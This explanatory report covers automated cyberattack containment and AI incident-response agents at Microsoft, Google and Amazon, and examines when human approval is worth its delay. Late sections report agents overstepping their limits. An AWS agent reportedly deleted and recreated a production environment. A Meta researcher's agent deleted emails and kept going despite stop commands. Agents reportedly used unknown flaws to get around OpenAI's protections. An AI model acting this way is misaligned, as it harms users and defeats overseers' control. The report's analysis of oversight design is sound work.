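During a cyberattack, waiting for a person's permission gives the intruder time to reach more computers. Some security systems therefore act first, and people review the action afterwards.

### What containment does

Intruders often start with one computer or one stolen password and spread from there, which security teams call *lateral movement*. *Containment* cuts off whatever the intruder already controls, for example by isolating a computer from the network, disabling an account or blocking a network address. These measures limit the damage but don't repair the system. *DeepStage* (2026), which trains an automated defender, lists them separately from repairs such as fixing the flaw or restoring settings.

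It is also hard to know when to end containment. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for an autonomous defender, points out that lifting containment early lets the intruder return with the stolen password, while keeping it in place indefinitely adds to the disruption. The password may still work after every visible trace of the attack has gone, so the system can't tell from its own evidence that the danger is over. It has to recognise this limit and hand the case to an operator, with enough context to finish the job. A person may therefore be more useful in releasing an account than in disabling it, for instance by phoning its owner and resetting the password.

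### How fast intruders spread

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracks *breakout time*, the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. It averaged 29 minutes in criminal intrusions in 2025, and the shortest was 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data began leaving the network within four minutes. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), from the security company ReliaQuest, reports an average of 34 minutes and a shortest time of four minutes.

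Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) describes the usual benchmark for analysts, a long-standing target of one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remediate it. A team that met the first two targets could answer a containment request after 11 minutes, which is 18 minutes before the average breakout but far too late for the fastest ones. Slow detection shrinks that margin, because breakout time is counted from the intruder's first access, not the alert. The margin disappears if the analyst is asleep or has twenty other requests to read.

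Both companies sell automated defences, so they have an interest in stressing speed, although their averages are close. Neither average shows what share of intrusions an 11-minute response would stop. Feminella and Keyes also describe quiet intrusions that last for months, in which a ten-minute wait would rarely matter.

### How Microsoft Defender contains an attack

Defender, Microsoft's security software for organisations, has a function called *automatic attack disruption*. According to Microsoft, it first combines signals from computers, user accounts, email, collaboration tools and online applications into a single incident. An unusual sign-in is weak evidence of an attack on its own, but stronger if suspicious activity follows on the same person's laptop. Defender then identifies the devices and accounts the intruder is using and contains them.

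Microsoft sets a confidence level of at least 99% for containment. It defines confidence as the *precision* of its detectors, the share of detections that are real attacks. To distinguish real attacks from false alarms, it combines machine-learning results, evidence from several products and expert judgement. It also tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely.

Defender can take these actions, among others:

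| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain a device | Blocks communication to and from a suspicious device |
| Isolate a device (in preview) | Cuts a compromised workstation off from nearly everything except security services, for a limited time |
| Disable a user | Suspends the account |
| Contain a user | Temporarily blocks the account's activity on protected devices without suspending it |
| Contain an address (in preview) | Stops protected devices communicating with a malicious address |

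None of them waits for confirmation. The settings could mislead an administrator about this, because one automation level for device groups is called "Semi - require approval for all folders". That approval covers ordinary clean-up work. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, attack disruption still runs on devices at the "Semi" level without manual approval.

This arrangement gives the system standing permission to act. The analyst can undo an action, but only after it has taken effect, so this power is weaker than a veto. Because the function is built in, an organisation may grant the permission without ever discussing which machines it should cover.

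Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains that a security administrator can exclude particular user accounts, groups of devices and network addresses. Microsoft advises against this because it weakens the protection. To opt out of the whole function, a customer has to open a support case, and then receives alerts without automatic action. Defender will not contain an excluded server automatically or prompt anyone to approve containment, so someone has to notice the attack and start the containment by hand.

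To reverse an action, the analyst opens the incident, which carries an "Attack Disruption" tag, and reviews a graph of the attack and a summary of what Defender did. The analyst then releases the device or enables the account. Microsoft warns analysts to finish investigating first, because releasing a device too early could let the attacker resume.

Other software can also undo a containment by accident. Some organisations run a program that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft notes that such a program could switch an account back on while the attack continues.

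### What the published figures measure

Microsoft produced the 99% figure for its own product. If it holds for a particular customer, at most about one containment in a hundred affects something that was not under attack. The figure does not measure how many attacks Defender misses or whether containment was the best response to a real attack, which matters more for some machines than for others.

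Precision can also fall as attackers and ordinary software change, and Microsoft says it evaluates its detectors continuously. If precision fell, a system could stop acting on its own and ask for human confirmation instead, an arrangement covered in the section on Google's agents.

Microsoft has also published a timeline of one attack on QNET, a direct-selling company:

| Seconds from the first alert | Event |
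|---|---|
| 0 | Two detection engines raise alerts within the same second. |
| 102 | Defender decides to isolate the device. |
| 116 | The isolation procedure starts. |
| 128 | The device is off the network. |

Microsoft saw no further malicious activity on the device and no attempt to spread to other devices. Deciding to isolate the device took most of the 128 seconds, so a faster network command would have saved little time. If an analyst had taken five minutes to approve the isolation, the total would have more than tripled, to just over seven minutes.

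QNET is a success story that Microsoft chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often the function works this well or what would have happened if Defender had waited. Microsoft writes only that the delay "could have been" decisive. 128 seconds is shorter than the fastest breakout time ReliaQuest reports, but longer than the fastest CrowdStrike reports. ReliaQuest says its platform lets security teams contain threats in four minutes on average.

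Microsoft asks for confirmation when there is more time. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes vulnerability shielding, a feature that restricts a system with a known flaw until the organisation installs the fix. Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* (2026) reports that before an attack, an AI agent simulates the effect of each restriction on 90 days of the organisation's real activity, and administrators must approve the plan. During an attack, Defender can apply the same kind of restriction by itself, under standing permission. The simulation gives administrators evidence about side effects that they could not get from reading a summary.

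### Asking only about medium-risk alerts

Blocking addresses automatically is risky on a college network, because many students may share one address and a single block could cut them all off. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built for such networks. The prototype uses fixed rules to set each alert's severity from features such as its type and frequency, and the severity determines whether a person must approve the response.

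| Severity | Response | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| High | The system can contain the threat immediately if the policy and safety checks allow it. | Standing permission |
| Medium | The system prepares an analysis and waits for an administrator. | Consent |
| Low | The system watches the address, and repeated alerts can raise the severity. | No containment to approve |

A language model writes the analysis, but it can't change the severity or choose the response. Huynh and colleagues restrict it because its output may be incomplete or unsupported by the evidence. The system also checks a list of protected addresses twice, the second time immediately before acting, so it won't block an address that an administrator protects while a request is waiting.

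The prototype records the administrator's decision separately from the result of the action. If an administrator approves a block and the firewall then fails to apply it, the decision stays "approved" and a second record shows the failure. With a single status, the team could mistake "failed" for a refusal by the administrator, or take "approved" to mean that the intruder was shut out. Separate records also matter for measuring a catch rate, because a technical failure does not reflect the administrator's judgement.

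When the program restarts after stopping partway through an action, it checks whether the firewall rule exists. If it can't tell, it puts the incident on hold for a person to review instead of repeating an action that may already have worked. Defender's main log has a similar gap, since it lists past actions without showing whether they are still in force, and Microsoft has added a separate status that shows this. A team may therefore need to know whether someone approved a containment, whether it worked and whether it still applies.

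In laboratory tests, the rules assigned the intended severity and response in all 30 cases at the boundaries between levels. Preparing a medium-risk alert took 31 seconds on average, and the language model accounted for nearly all of that time. When eight such alerts arrived together, one waited almost two minutes before the model began processing it. An attack that sets off many alerts could therefore delay requests for approval when they are most urgent.

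The model's analysis did not justify the delay in these tests. Fixed rules with prewritten advice passed all the automatic quality checks in all 30 runs, compared with 18 of 30 when the model was included. But the model was very small, and the tests used familiar types of alert that already had good advice. A stronger model might help with an unfamiliar attack. Huynh and colleagues did not try the prototype with working administrators over time or measure how often it would block the wrong address.

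A more basic weakness of the tiers is that they reflect how dangerous the attack is, but not how much harm the response will do. A severe attack on an essential machine would qualify for immediate containment unless someone had remembered to put that machine on the protected list.

### An office laptop and a hospital server

Suppose a security system detects an intruder on two machines in a hospital at 3 a.m. One is an accountant's laptop, and the other is the server that holds the medication records for every ward. The system could use the same command to disconnect both from the network.

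For the laptop, assume that one alert in a hundred is wrong and that a wrong isolation keeps the accountant from working for four hours. An analyst who caught every error would save an average of 2.4 minutes of work per alert. Reading the request would probably take longer than that, and the delay would give the intruder more time. The hospital should give the system standing permission to isolate laptops and give the accountant an easy way to report a mistake.

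Suppose 300 staff each lose an hour of work when the server is isolated. If one alert in 100 is false, a perfect check of the detection would save an average of three hours of work per alert, which looks worthwhile. But staff would also lose 300 hours in each of the 99 cases where the attack is real, so someone has to decide whether stopping the intruder is worth cutting off the wards.

The command is easy to reverse on both machines. Once an analyst releases the laptop, the accountant goes back to work, but reconnecting the server does not undo a dose that a nurse missed while it was disconnected. The loss also falls on patients and nurses, who have no part in the security team's decision.

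Acting on the server therefore requires approval from a named owner, such as the manager responsible for the wards that night. The owner may know that a ward is handling an emergency, or that the staff can work from paper records for two hours. The owner also has the authority to accept the disruption, and may well approve it quickly, because an intruder who damages the server could put it out of use for much longer.

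While the owner decides, the system could take a narrower step, such as blocking the compromised account but leaving the wards connected. Defender similarly isolates only workstations automatically, and for critical machines Microsoft describes more selective blocking that avoids lost productivity. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Defender ora blocca automaticamente i PC compromessi* warns that isolating a device in industry or healthcare without reliable verification could interrupt older applications or control systems.

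The hospital also has to choose in advance what happens if the owner doesn't answer. It could name a deputy, or let the isolation go ahead after ten minutes, in which case the owner could still block it but would no longer have to approve it. Leaving the request open indefinitely would give the intruder more time.

### AI in industrial control systems

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published joint guidance on using AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as the pumps in a water plant. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), advises owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop.

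CISA and its partner agencies worry that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend building in points where a person must intervene, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor gives a different result. If the AI only makes recommendations, operators can review them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can produce plausible but false information.

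Besides human involvement, the advice includes a way for owners to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. Operators should also keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, including vibration sensors and their own senses. Keeping manual skills addresses Bainbridge's worry about operators losing the skill to step in, and the other evidence gives them information that does not depend on the AI.

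The American Hospital Association (2025) notes that hospitals can apply the guidance to their energy, ventilation and life-safety systems. The guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU duties covered in the section on the law.

American agencies followed in April 2026 with CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. Zero trust means checking each user and device instead of trusting everything inside the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* describes how hard it is to introduce such controls in plants that put continuous operation and physical safety first.

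The main objection to human confirmation is that it favours the attacker. Feminella and Keyes call manual handling of alerts "a losing battle" and recommend disabling users or isolating machines instantly when confidence is high. Their argument is persuasive for office computers, where isolating a machine by mistake does limited harm. It is much weaker for the equipment that runs a plant, since disconnecting a controller partway through a chemical process could cause the accident that the defenders want to prevent. The agencies also warn that attackers can manipulate AI systems into producing wrong outcomes. If an AI system could shut down a plant without human confirmation, an intruder might try to make it do so.

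A plant can reduce the conflict by deciding in advance which connections it can safely lose. For instance, cutting the link between the office network and the control network might leave the pumps running under local control. If engineers have tested this, the security system can cut the link immediately but get the operators' confirmation before it acts on anything closer to the pumps.

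## Google's incident response agents and their levels of approval

Companies that run large online services now use agents much like the one that proposed restarting the failing checkout. *AI in SRE*, a Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's agents in unusual detail. It explains how the company's site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep services such as Search and YouTube running, decide what an agent may do without human approval. With AI, Google's programmers may produce up to four times as much code, and the SREs doubt that people working by hand could keep up with the resulting changes and failures.

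### Five levels of autonomy

Google divides incident response into five tasks and defines each level of autonomy by which tasks software performs:

| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves | Carries out the action | Directs a response with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person or software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
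| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Google is inconsistent about monitoring at L0, which its table gives to automation and its text to people.

At L2, the agent waits for an engineer to approve its plan. At L3, it has standing permission to act in specific, well-understood situations, and the engineer often just gets a notification. At L4, it would also handle unfamiliar incidents from start to finish, and would change course or undo its own actions if they didn't work.

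Google's main incident agent, AI Operator, is the first to respond to an alert. It tests several explanations at once, guided by examples of how experts investigated similar incidents, then chooses a mitigation. It works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept its suggestion, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts alone. If it can't find the cause, or the situation falls outside its limits, it calls an engineer and posts everything it has found.

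"Minor" describes the incident and "critical" describes the action, so an agent might propose a critical action for a minor incident, such as cutting off a whole group of servers to fix a small rise in errors. Google therefore has a separate system evaluate each action before the agent takes it.

### From proposal to verification

AI Operator can't change a running service directly. It sends each request to a control layer called Actus, which applies fixed rules. For example, if a faulty release is causing errors in one cell (a group of machines that handles part of the traffic), AI Operator might request a drain, which sends the cell's traffic elsewhere.

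1. AI Operator picks the drain from a list of permitted tools, and Actus fills in the details to make an exact plan.
2. Actus does a dry run, which predicts the outcome and how much of the service the drain would affect, without changing anything.
3. Actus checks that an open incident justifies the drain.
4. It checks for other actions under way at the same time.
5. It scores the risk under current conditions, such as other incidents, software releases in progress and the time of day.
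6. If the other cells have enough spare capacity and the drain stays within a company-wide rate limit, Actus carries it out.
7. Actus checks whether the drain took effect. AI Operator then waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears, and if it doesn't, investigates again and looks for another mitigation.

Actus makes several checks that the person approving the action would otherwise have to make. The capacity check guards against the kind of failure Google had with its home speakers in 2017, when engineers moved traffic and the errors moved with it. The check for other actions could reveal that a colleague is halfway through moving a database, if that work appears in a system Actus can read. The same rules apply when a person requests the drain.

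These checks establish that an action is reasonably safe, but not that it is the right one, because an open incident can justify some action without justifying the one proposed. If AI Operator blamed the wrong cell, and the other cells had room for that cell's traffic, the drain could pass every check and leave customers with the same errors.

### The downgrade and the Red Button

If AI Operator requests permission to act alone and Actus detects a high risk score or an abnormal state in the running services, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. For example, draining a cell may be riskier when regional traffic peaks than on a quiet night, so the same request could need approval at 8 p.m. but not at 4 a.m. This check makes up for the fact that the people who grant standing permission can't foresee every condition in which the agent will use it.

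The inequality for judging a confirmation supports the downgrade. Suppose abnormal conditions raise the share of wrong proposals from 5% to 20% and the engineer's response time from five minutes to ten. If the other invented numbers from the checkout example stay the same, confirmation is worth having when the engineer catches more than about 9% of the wrong proposals, down from 19%.

Even 9% may be difficult, though, because the downgrade sends the hardest cases to engineers who get little practice now that the agent handles the routine ones. A large outage could also raise the risk score of many requests at once, leaving a few engineers with a queue.

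Engineers can also press Google's "Red Button", which can pause every agent action in progress or block new ones. It can also revoke L3 permission everywhere, so that all actions with standing permission need consent instead. This veto over all the agents has the timing problem that Dekker and Woods found among air traffic controllers. Early in an outage, an engineer may not know whether the agents are causing the trouble or containing it. A pause could also leave a repair half finished.

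### What Google measured

Google reports that giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about an incident's cause cut the average time to mitigate it by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the comparison, between incidents with and without the hypothesis, as an A/B test. Google also reports that dashboards gathering the relevant evidence for each incident cut the average time by about 44% for the incidents they support, but it doesn't explain how it made that comparison.

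Both gains came from helping people who still decided what to do, so neither shows how much time Google would save by removing approval. If a mitigation takes 28 minutes and five of those are taken up by waiting for approval, removing the approval step would save at most 18% of the time.

Google says only that AI Operator has run successfully across thousands of incidents. It doesn't report what share of the agent's mitigations were correct or what share engineers rejected, so nobody outside the company can estimate how often engineers catch a wrong one.

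Krafton, which makes the game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, also cut its average repair time without autonomous agents, from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, according to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*. Junghun Kim, an engineer there, credited the company's whole incident response system, not "some sort of AI magic". Kim said Krafton limits AI to assistance because it can still misjudge an incident and take an action that is hard to roll back. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) reports less clear results for an Amazon team over 17 weeks and 232 incidents. Resolution times fell in the first half of that period and then swung widely.

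### Approval as a temporary stage

Google expects most L2 approvals to disappear. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that L2 applies when a safety check fails, or as a "short-lived" stage that helps people trust the safeguards. To move to L3, an agent must be precise and reliable enough to "overcome human hesitancy".

This is reasonable when the engineer's job is to check the diagnosis, because that check matters less as the agent makes fewer mistakes. But when the job is to accept a loss, someone with authority must still do it, even if only by setting a limit in advance on what the agent may disrupt.

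To decide whether to promote an agent, Google runs it every night on recent incidents and compares its answers with records of what resolved each one. Google calls the best records, which human experts have verified, "Golden" data. To get credit for suggesting a rollback, an agent must name the exact program and version. Google promotes an agent only for specific situations in which the agent has a sustained, statistically significant record of success.

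The weak point is how Google collects some of the verified records. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, software suggests which mitigation they applied, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This is meant to spare people tedious labelling, but a tired engineer may confirm a suggestion that is only nearly right. Google would then be grading its agents against an answer that software wrote. It also selects a varied sample of incidents for manual review, which should expose some of these errors.

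Google recognises this danger in code review. It warns that if engineers try to review four to ten times as much code line by line, they will tire and start "rubber-stamping" it. It wants them to review designs and policies instead. This is also a reason to ask for fewer approvals during incidents and to put more care into the rules for what agents may do without approval.

### Manual skill

Google also argues that trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". It wants engineers to spend their time designing limits for agents and checking the data used to test them.

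That is sensible for some skills. An engineer gains little from remembering the commands that drain a cell if Actus can do it more safely. But Google's design still depends on people being able to work out why an unfamiliar system is failing. They get the downgraded requests, the cases AI Operator can't solve and, at L3, any response that needs several steps. A companion article, Malesevic and Heiser's *AI in SRE*, says that agents need well-defined backups, "automated or manual", and that continuity plans must allow for AI failures; a manual backup works only if there are people who can carry it out.

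Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they seldom use applies directly here, but there is little evidence from software operations. In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, presented at a 2026 conference for reliability engineers, Budichenko warned that junior engineers had never learned manual skills and that senior engineers' skills had declined because they relied too much on AI. The slides contain no measurements of this, so the warning is better read as a practitioner's impression.

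Nuclear operators keep up their skills with simulators, and Google's engineers could do something similar with records of past incidents. Google's software reconstructs what responders did, step by step, from chat messages, notes and commands, and Google already uses these records to train and test agents. Engineers could diagnose an old incident before seeing the agent's answer or the actual cause. Their results would also show how much skill they were losing, if any.

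### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft sells an incident agent to customers of Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for someone to press Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards.

Microsoft gives an example that begins at 3:47 a.m. with an alert about high memory use. The agent finds memory at 94% and rising since 1:30, sees no recent software releases, and notes that a restart solved a similar problem in January. It proposes another restart. Once someone approves, it restarts the program, finds memory at 42% and reports the incident resolved.

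The request gives the engineer more than a one-line summary, but the agent selected all the evidence, and nothing prompts the engineer to add facts the agent lacks. The final check is also weak, because restarting a program usually frees its memory regardless of what was filling it. A drop in memory use therefore doesn't confirm the diagnosis. A second restart for the same problem suggests that a fault remains.

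Microsoft lets customers write incident response plans, each of which matches certain incidents to an agent and a mode. During 2026 it changed what happens if the customer leaves the settings alone:

| Setting | March 2026 | June and October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default for a new agent | Review | Review |
| Default for a new incident response plan | Review | Autonomous |
| Effect of the agent's setting on its plans | Sets the maximum autonomy | Applies only if a plan has no setting of its own |

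In March, Microsoft limited every plan to Review unless the customer changed the agent's own setting. By June, Microsoft had made that setting a fallback, so plans may now act without asking even when the agent's settings page shows "Review". An earlier Microsoft announcement said that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval.

Other safeguards partly offset the change. New agents can only read data until the customer grants more access, and the agent blocks commands that delete things or touch stored passwords and keys. Microsoft also recommends starting new plans in Review. Its notice explaining the risks of Autonomous mode opens only when the administrator clicks an icon.

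In review mode, the agent asks for approval only before changing Azure infrastructure, so it can send emails or post messages without asking unless the customer adds a rule. Only people with the agent's administrator role can approve a change. An on-call engineer without that role would have to reach an administrator, who may know the service less well.

Microsoft's advice on choosing a mode is contradictory. *Run Modes* recommends Review mode for incidents in production services, but *Incident Response Plans* recommends Autonomous mode for the most severe outages (P1) and Review for milder alerts. Google does roughly the opposite of *Incident Response Plans* and lets its agent act alone on minor incidents.

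Whether an agent should wait for approval depends on how much damage a wrong action could do compared with a few minutes of delay. Severity alone doesn't decide this, because an outage ten times as severe may cause ten times as much harm from each minute of delay, from a wrong action and from a false rejection. Both sides of the inequality would then rise tenfold, and the answer would stay the same. When a website is completely down, a needless restart can hardly make things worse, so the agent might as well try it. If a database is corrupting its records, a wrong repair could destroy the good copies, so waiting for approval is probably worthwhile even though the incident is just as severe.

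### Why consistent approval proves little

Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's recommendations in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous mode for whatever they are "always approving". An engineer might always approve because the agent is always right or because they have stopped checking, and the approvals look the same either way.

Suppose an agent proposes the same kind of restart 20 times in a month, and the engineer never rejects a correct proposal. The chance of 20 approvals in a row depends on both the agent and the engineer:

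| Proposals that are wrong | Wrong proposals the engineer catches | Chance of 20 straight approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 83% |
| 20% | 90% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% |
| 20% | None | 100% |

An agent that is wrong a fifth of the time but works with an engineer who approves everything is therefore more likely to gain autonomy than a reliable agent that works with a careful engineer.

A month is also too short for rare errors to show up. Even if the engineer caught every mistake, 20 correct proposals in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 14%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 correct proposals in a row.

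A company could learn more by checking a week later whether each restart had solved the problem. It could also ask engineers to diagnose some incidents before they see the agent's answer, or include a few deliberately wrong proposals and count how many the engineers reject. A later section describes experiments that measured approval behaviour in similar ways.

Promotion can also go further than anyone intended. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) studies agents that build and release software, and warns that small extensions of authority may each look justified but together shift control of releases from people to agents. A team that switches one trigger to Autonomous every month could likewise hand over control without ever deciding to. An expiry date on each permission would force the team to reconsider it.

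The low harm of a mistaken action is a better reason to automate it than a run of approvals. In an August 2026 article, Sanchit Mehta, an engineering manager at Microsoft, calls human review the right safeguard for irreversible actions with serious consequences. But if every meaningful action needs approval, Mehta writes, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". Mehta proposes assuming that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, and making more actions safe enough that this won't matter much. By this reasoning, a restart can be automated because a mistaken one does little harm. A team can test that without knowing how carefully anyone read the approval requests.

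### How often agents misdiagnose failures

Published estimates of how often incident agents are right range from about 10% to 100%. Budichenko cites OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 real failures from three companies' systems, on which the best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found the cause in 11% of cases. The models gave equally confident explanations whether they were right or wrong. Augment Code, which sells an incident agent, puts the best OpenRCA result in mid-2026 at about 35%, with Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger models have come out since, so the current figure is probably higher.

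Agents do much better with simple faults and good access. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) introduced ten faults into a company's test system. Their agent, which had read-only access, named the correct cause every time, although a stricter review found two of its explanations incomplete. The agent could query the live system and had relevant written instructions for nine of the ten faults, but engineers can't count on either advantage in an unfamiliar failure.

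Agents can also report problems that don't exist. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, tested four agents on a demonstration shop with 24 connected services. Without the product the researchers' company sells, the agents correctly diagnosed the cause of a fault 75% of the time, and some reported incidents when the system was healthy. Claude Code averaged 348 seconds per question about the healthy system, compared with 92 seconds when there was a real fault. An engineer confirming an agent's proposal may therefore need to check whether anything is broken.

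A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good repair. Only seven of the ten summaries in Senja and colleagues' test recommended fixes an engineer could carry out as written. One told the engineer to look for a missing program in Amazon's store of software packages, but the program had come from a different store. Another suggested checking the connection to a password-storage system, though none of the evidence pointed there. Two raters scored the summaries, and a working on-call engineer settled their disagreements. The engineer also lowered four scores where both raters had given full marks, which suggests that someone who knows the system can catch errors that a careful reader misses.

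Senja and colleagues also interviewed six engineers at the company. All six used the agent's diagnosis to form their first theory but questioned its fixes. "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it," one said. None proposed full autonomy, and they preferred to let the agent start with a short list of approved commands and to extend the list only after long experience of correct results.

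This scepticism is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often engineers would catch the agent's mistakes. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning also said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough. The engineers' trust in the diagnosis may be the greater danger. In one real incident, the agent correctly reported that a server couldn't download a program, but missed that an automatic clean-up rule had deleted it. The agent couldn't access the system that held the rule, and its summary didn't mention this gap. An engineer who checked only the proposed fix could easily have accepted the incomplete explanation.

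The agent was most useful to people who knew least about the failing system. Engineers estimated that it saved 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar faults, but only two to five on routine ones. One person who had been at the company for three months said the agent explained an unfamiliar system clearly enough to show them the next step. Agents may therefore make up for some lost skill, but the people they help most are also the least able to tell when a diagnosis is wrong.

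### Agents as first responders

Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that companies should stop waking engineers first. Tane writes that alert thresholds and on-call rotas exist because human attention is scarce. Agents could investigate thousands of weak signals that nobody has time to look at, fix what they can and call a person only for something new. They would usually finish by proposing a code change with evidence for it, and the engineer would "say yes or no". Tane is building a company on this idea.

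Anthropic already has an agent that responds first when its automated building and testing of software fails. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer recalls hearing at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests weren't running. The engineer asked the agent, which found that the tests had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. Investigating and fixing such a problem used to take about an hour. This is a favourable case for Tane, though, because tests that don't run mainly delay the company's own programmers, and a wrong answer does less harm than it would in a service that customers are using.

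Tane suggests that sceptical teams try an agent on their noisiest alert. For two weeks the agent posts its conclusion before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often an engineer concludes something different. Engineers who read the agent's answer first are likely to agree with it, so the count has the same flaw as counting approvals. An alert that everyone ignores is also probably false most of the time, so an agent could score well by always reporting that nothing is wrong. The trial would be more convincing if engineers wrote down their own conclusions before reading the agent's and the team included some serious incidents.

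Hochstein replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents, but doubts that they will always call for help with the ones they can't handle. They may instead attempt a fix that makes the incident worse. The people who step in will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein doesn't expect better models to solve this, because more capable agents may be harder to predict. As an example, Hochstein cites an OpenAI talk about agents that used previously unknown security flaws to get around the company's own protections.

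The two disagree mainly about whether an agent can recognize, before it acts, that it can't handle an incident. AI Operator calls an engineer when it can't identify a cause, but that rule doesn't cover cases where it confidently identifies the wrong one. When its first mitigation fails, AI Operator investigates again and forms a new plan, which could become the spiral that Hochstein describes. Google requires limits on how fast agents can act and automatic cut-offs for runaway loops, but it doesn't say how many failed mitigations AI Operator may attempt before it has to call someone.

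A sensible limit would be to require confirmation after one failed mitigation. If a fix doesn't work, the diagnosis behind it was probably wrong or incomplete, so the next proposal is more likely to be wrong too and confirmation is more valuable. The rule would add few confirmations in routine incidents, where the first fix usually works, and the engineer would arrive with one change to understand instead of six.

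It must also be clear whether the engineer or the agent is in charge. Barnes and colleagues warn that unclear authority during an incident can delay mitigation or lead to conflicting actions, and they find little research on how developers override agents. A company could decide in advance that the agent loses its standing permission as soon as an engineer takes over, and regains it only when the engineer restores it.

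## Amazon's outage and its read-only triage agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, makes an AI coding agent called Kiro that can also run commands on live systems. In mid-December 2025, an AWS service failed after the company's engineers let Kiro make changes. Eight months later, a developer on the team that runs Kiro's servers described how the team uses an agent that investigates alarms and can change very little. Both the outage and the later design depended more on the agent's permissions than on any rule about who should approve its actions.

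### What happened in December 2025

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it, and Amazon published a statement disputing the report. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report.

Some facts are common ground. The failure affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Engineers were using an AI tool at the time, which Amazon called a coincidence. The rest is in dispute or unconfirmed:

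| Point | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| What Kiro did | It decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent resolve a problem without intervening | User error, specifically misconfigured access controls |
| Second outage | Another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, played a part in one | It did not happen in AWS |

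TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon said nothing about the deletion. Amazon called the claim that the second outage affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

Engineers often delete and recreate a test environment, because nobody depends on it and they can rebuild it from stored templates. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent used this ordinary remedy in production, where it was very disruptive because customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

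### Permissions borrowed from an engineer

According to The Decoder's summary, engineers normally needed a second person's approval to make such changes, but these engineers did not. AWS treated the agent as an extension of its operator and gave it the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

On AWS, a *role* is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. When an agent works under an engineer's role, AWS handles its commands as if the engineer had typed them. If the role lets the engineer delete an environment without a second approval, the agent can too.

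A two-person rule can therefore fail without anyone deciding to break it. The engineer may assume that the system will block any change that needs a colleague's approval, while whoever set up the role may assume that engineers will ask a colleague first. Both assumptions are reasonable, but because the rule exists only in a written procedure, the system doesn't block the agent's command.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. Any tool or person with the same permission could have made the mistake, but they may not have been equally likely to make it. An engineer may hold an unnecessary permission for years without thinking of using it, whereas an agent looking for a fix may consider anything its permissions allow. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but that doesn't show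 they are equally rare.

Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, and that users configure what it may do. The engineer may have switched off these requests, in which case nobody confirmed the deletion, or may have approved the deletion without catching the error. A senior AWS employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests that they had switched the requests off. A better approval screen would help only if the requests were left on.

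An instruction to an agent is also a weak substitute for a limit on its permissions. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a researcher at Meta who told an agent to suggest which emails to delete but to wait for further instructions before acting. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. The researcher sent several stop commands from a phone, but the agent kept going until the researcher shut down the program. If the agent had only had permission to read the mailbox, it could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

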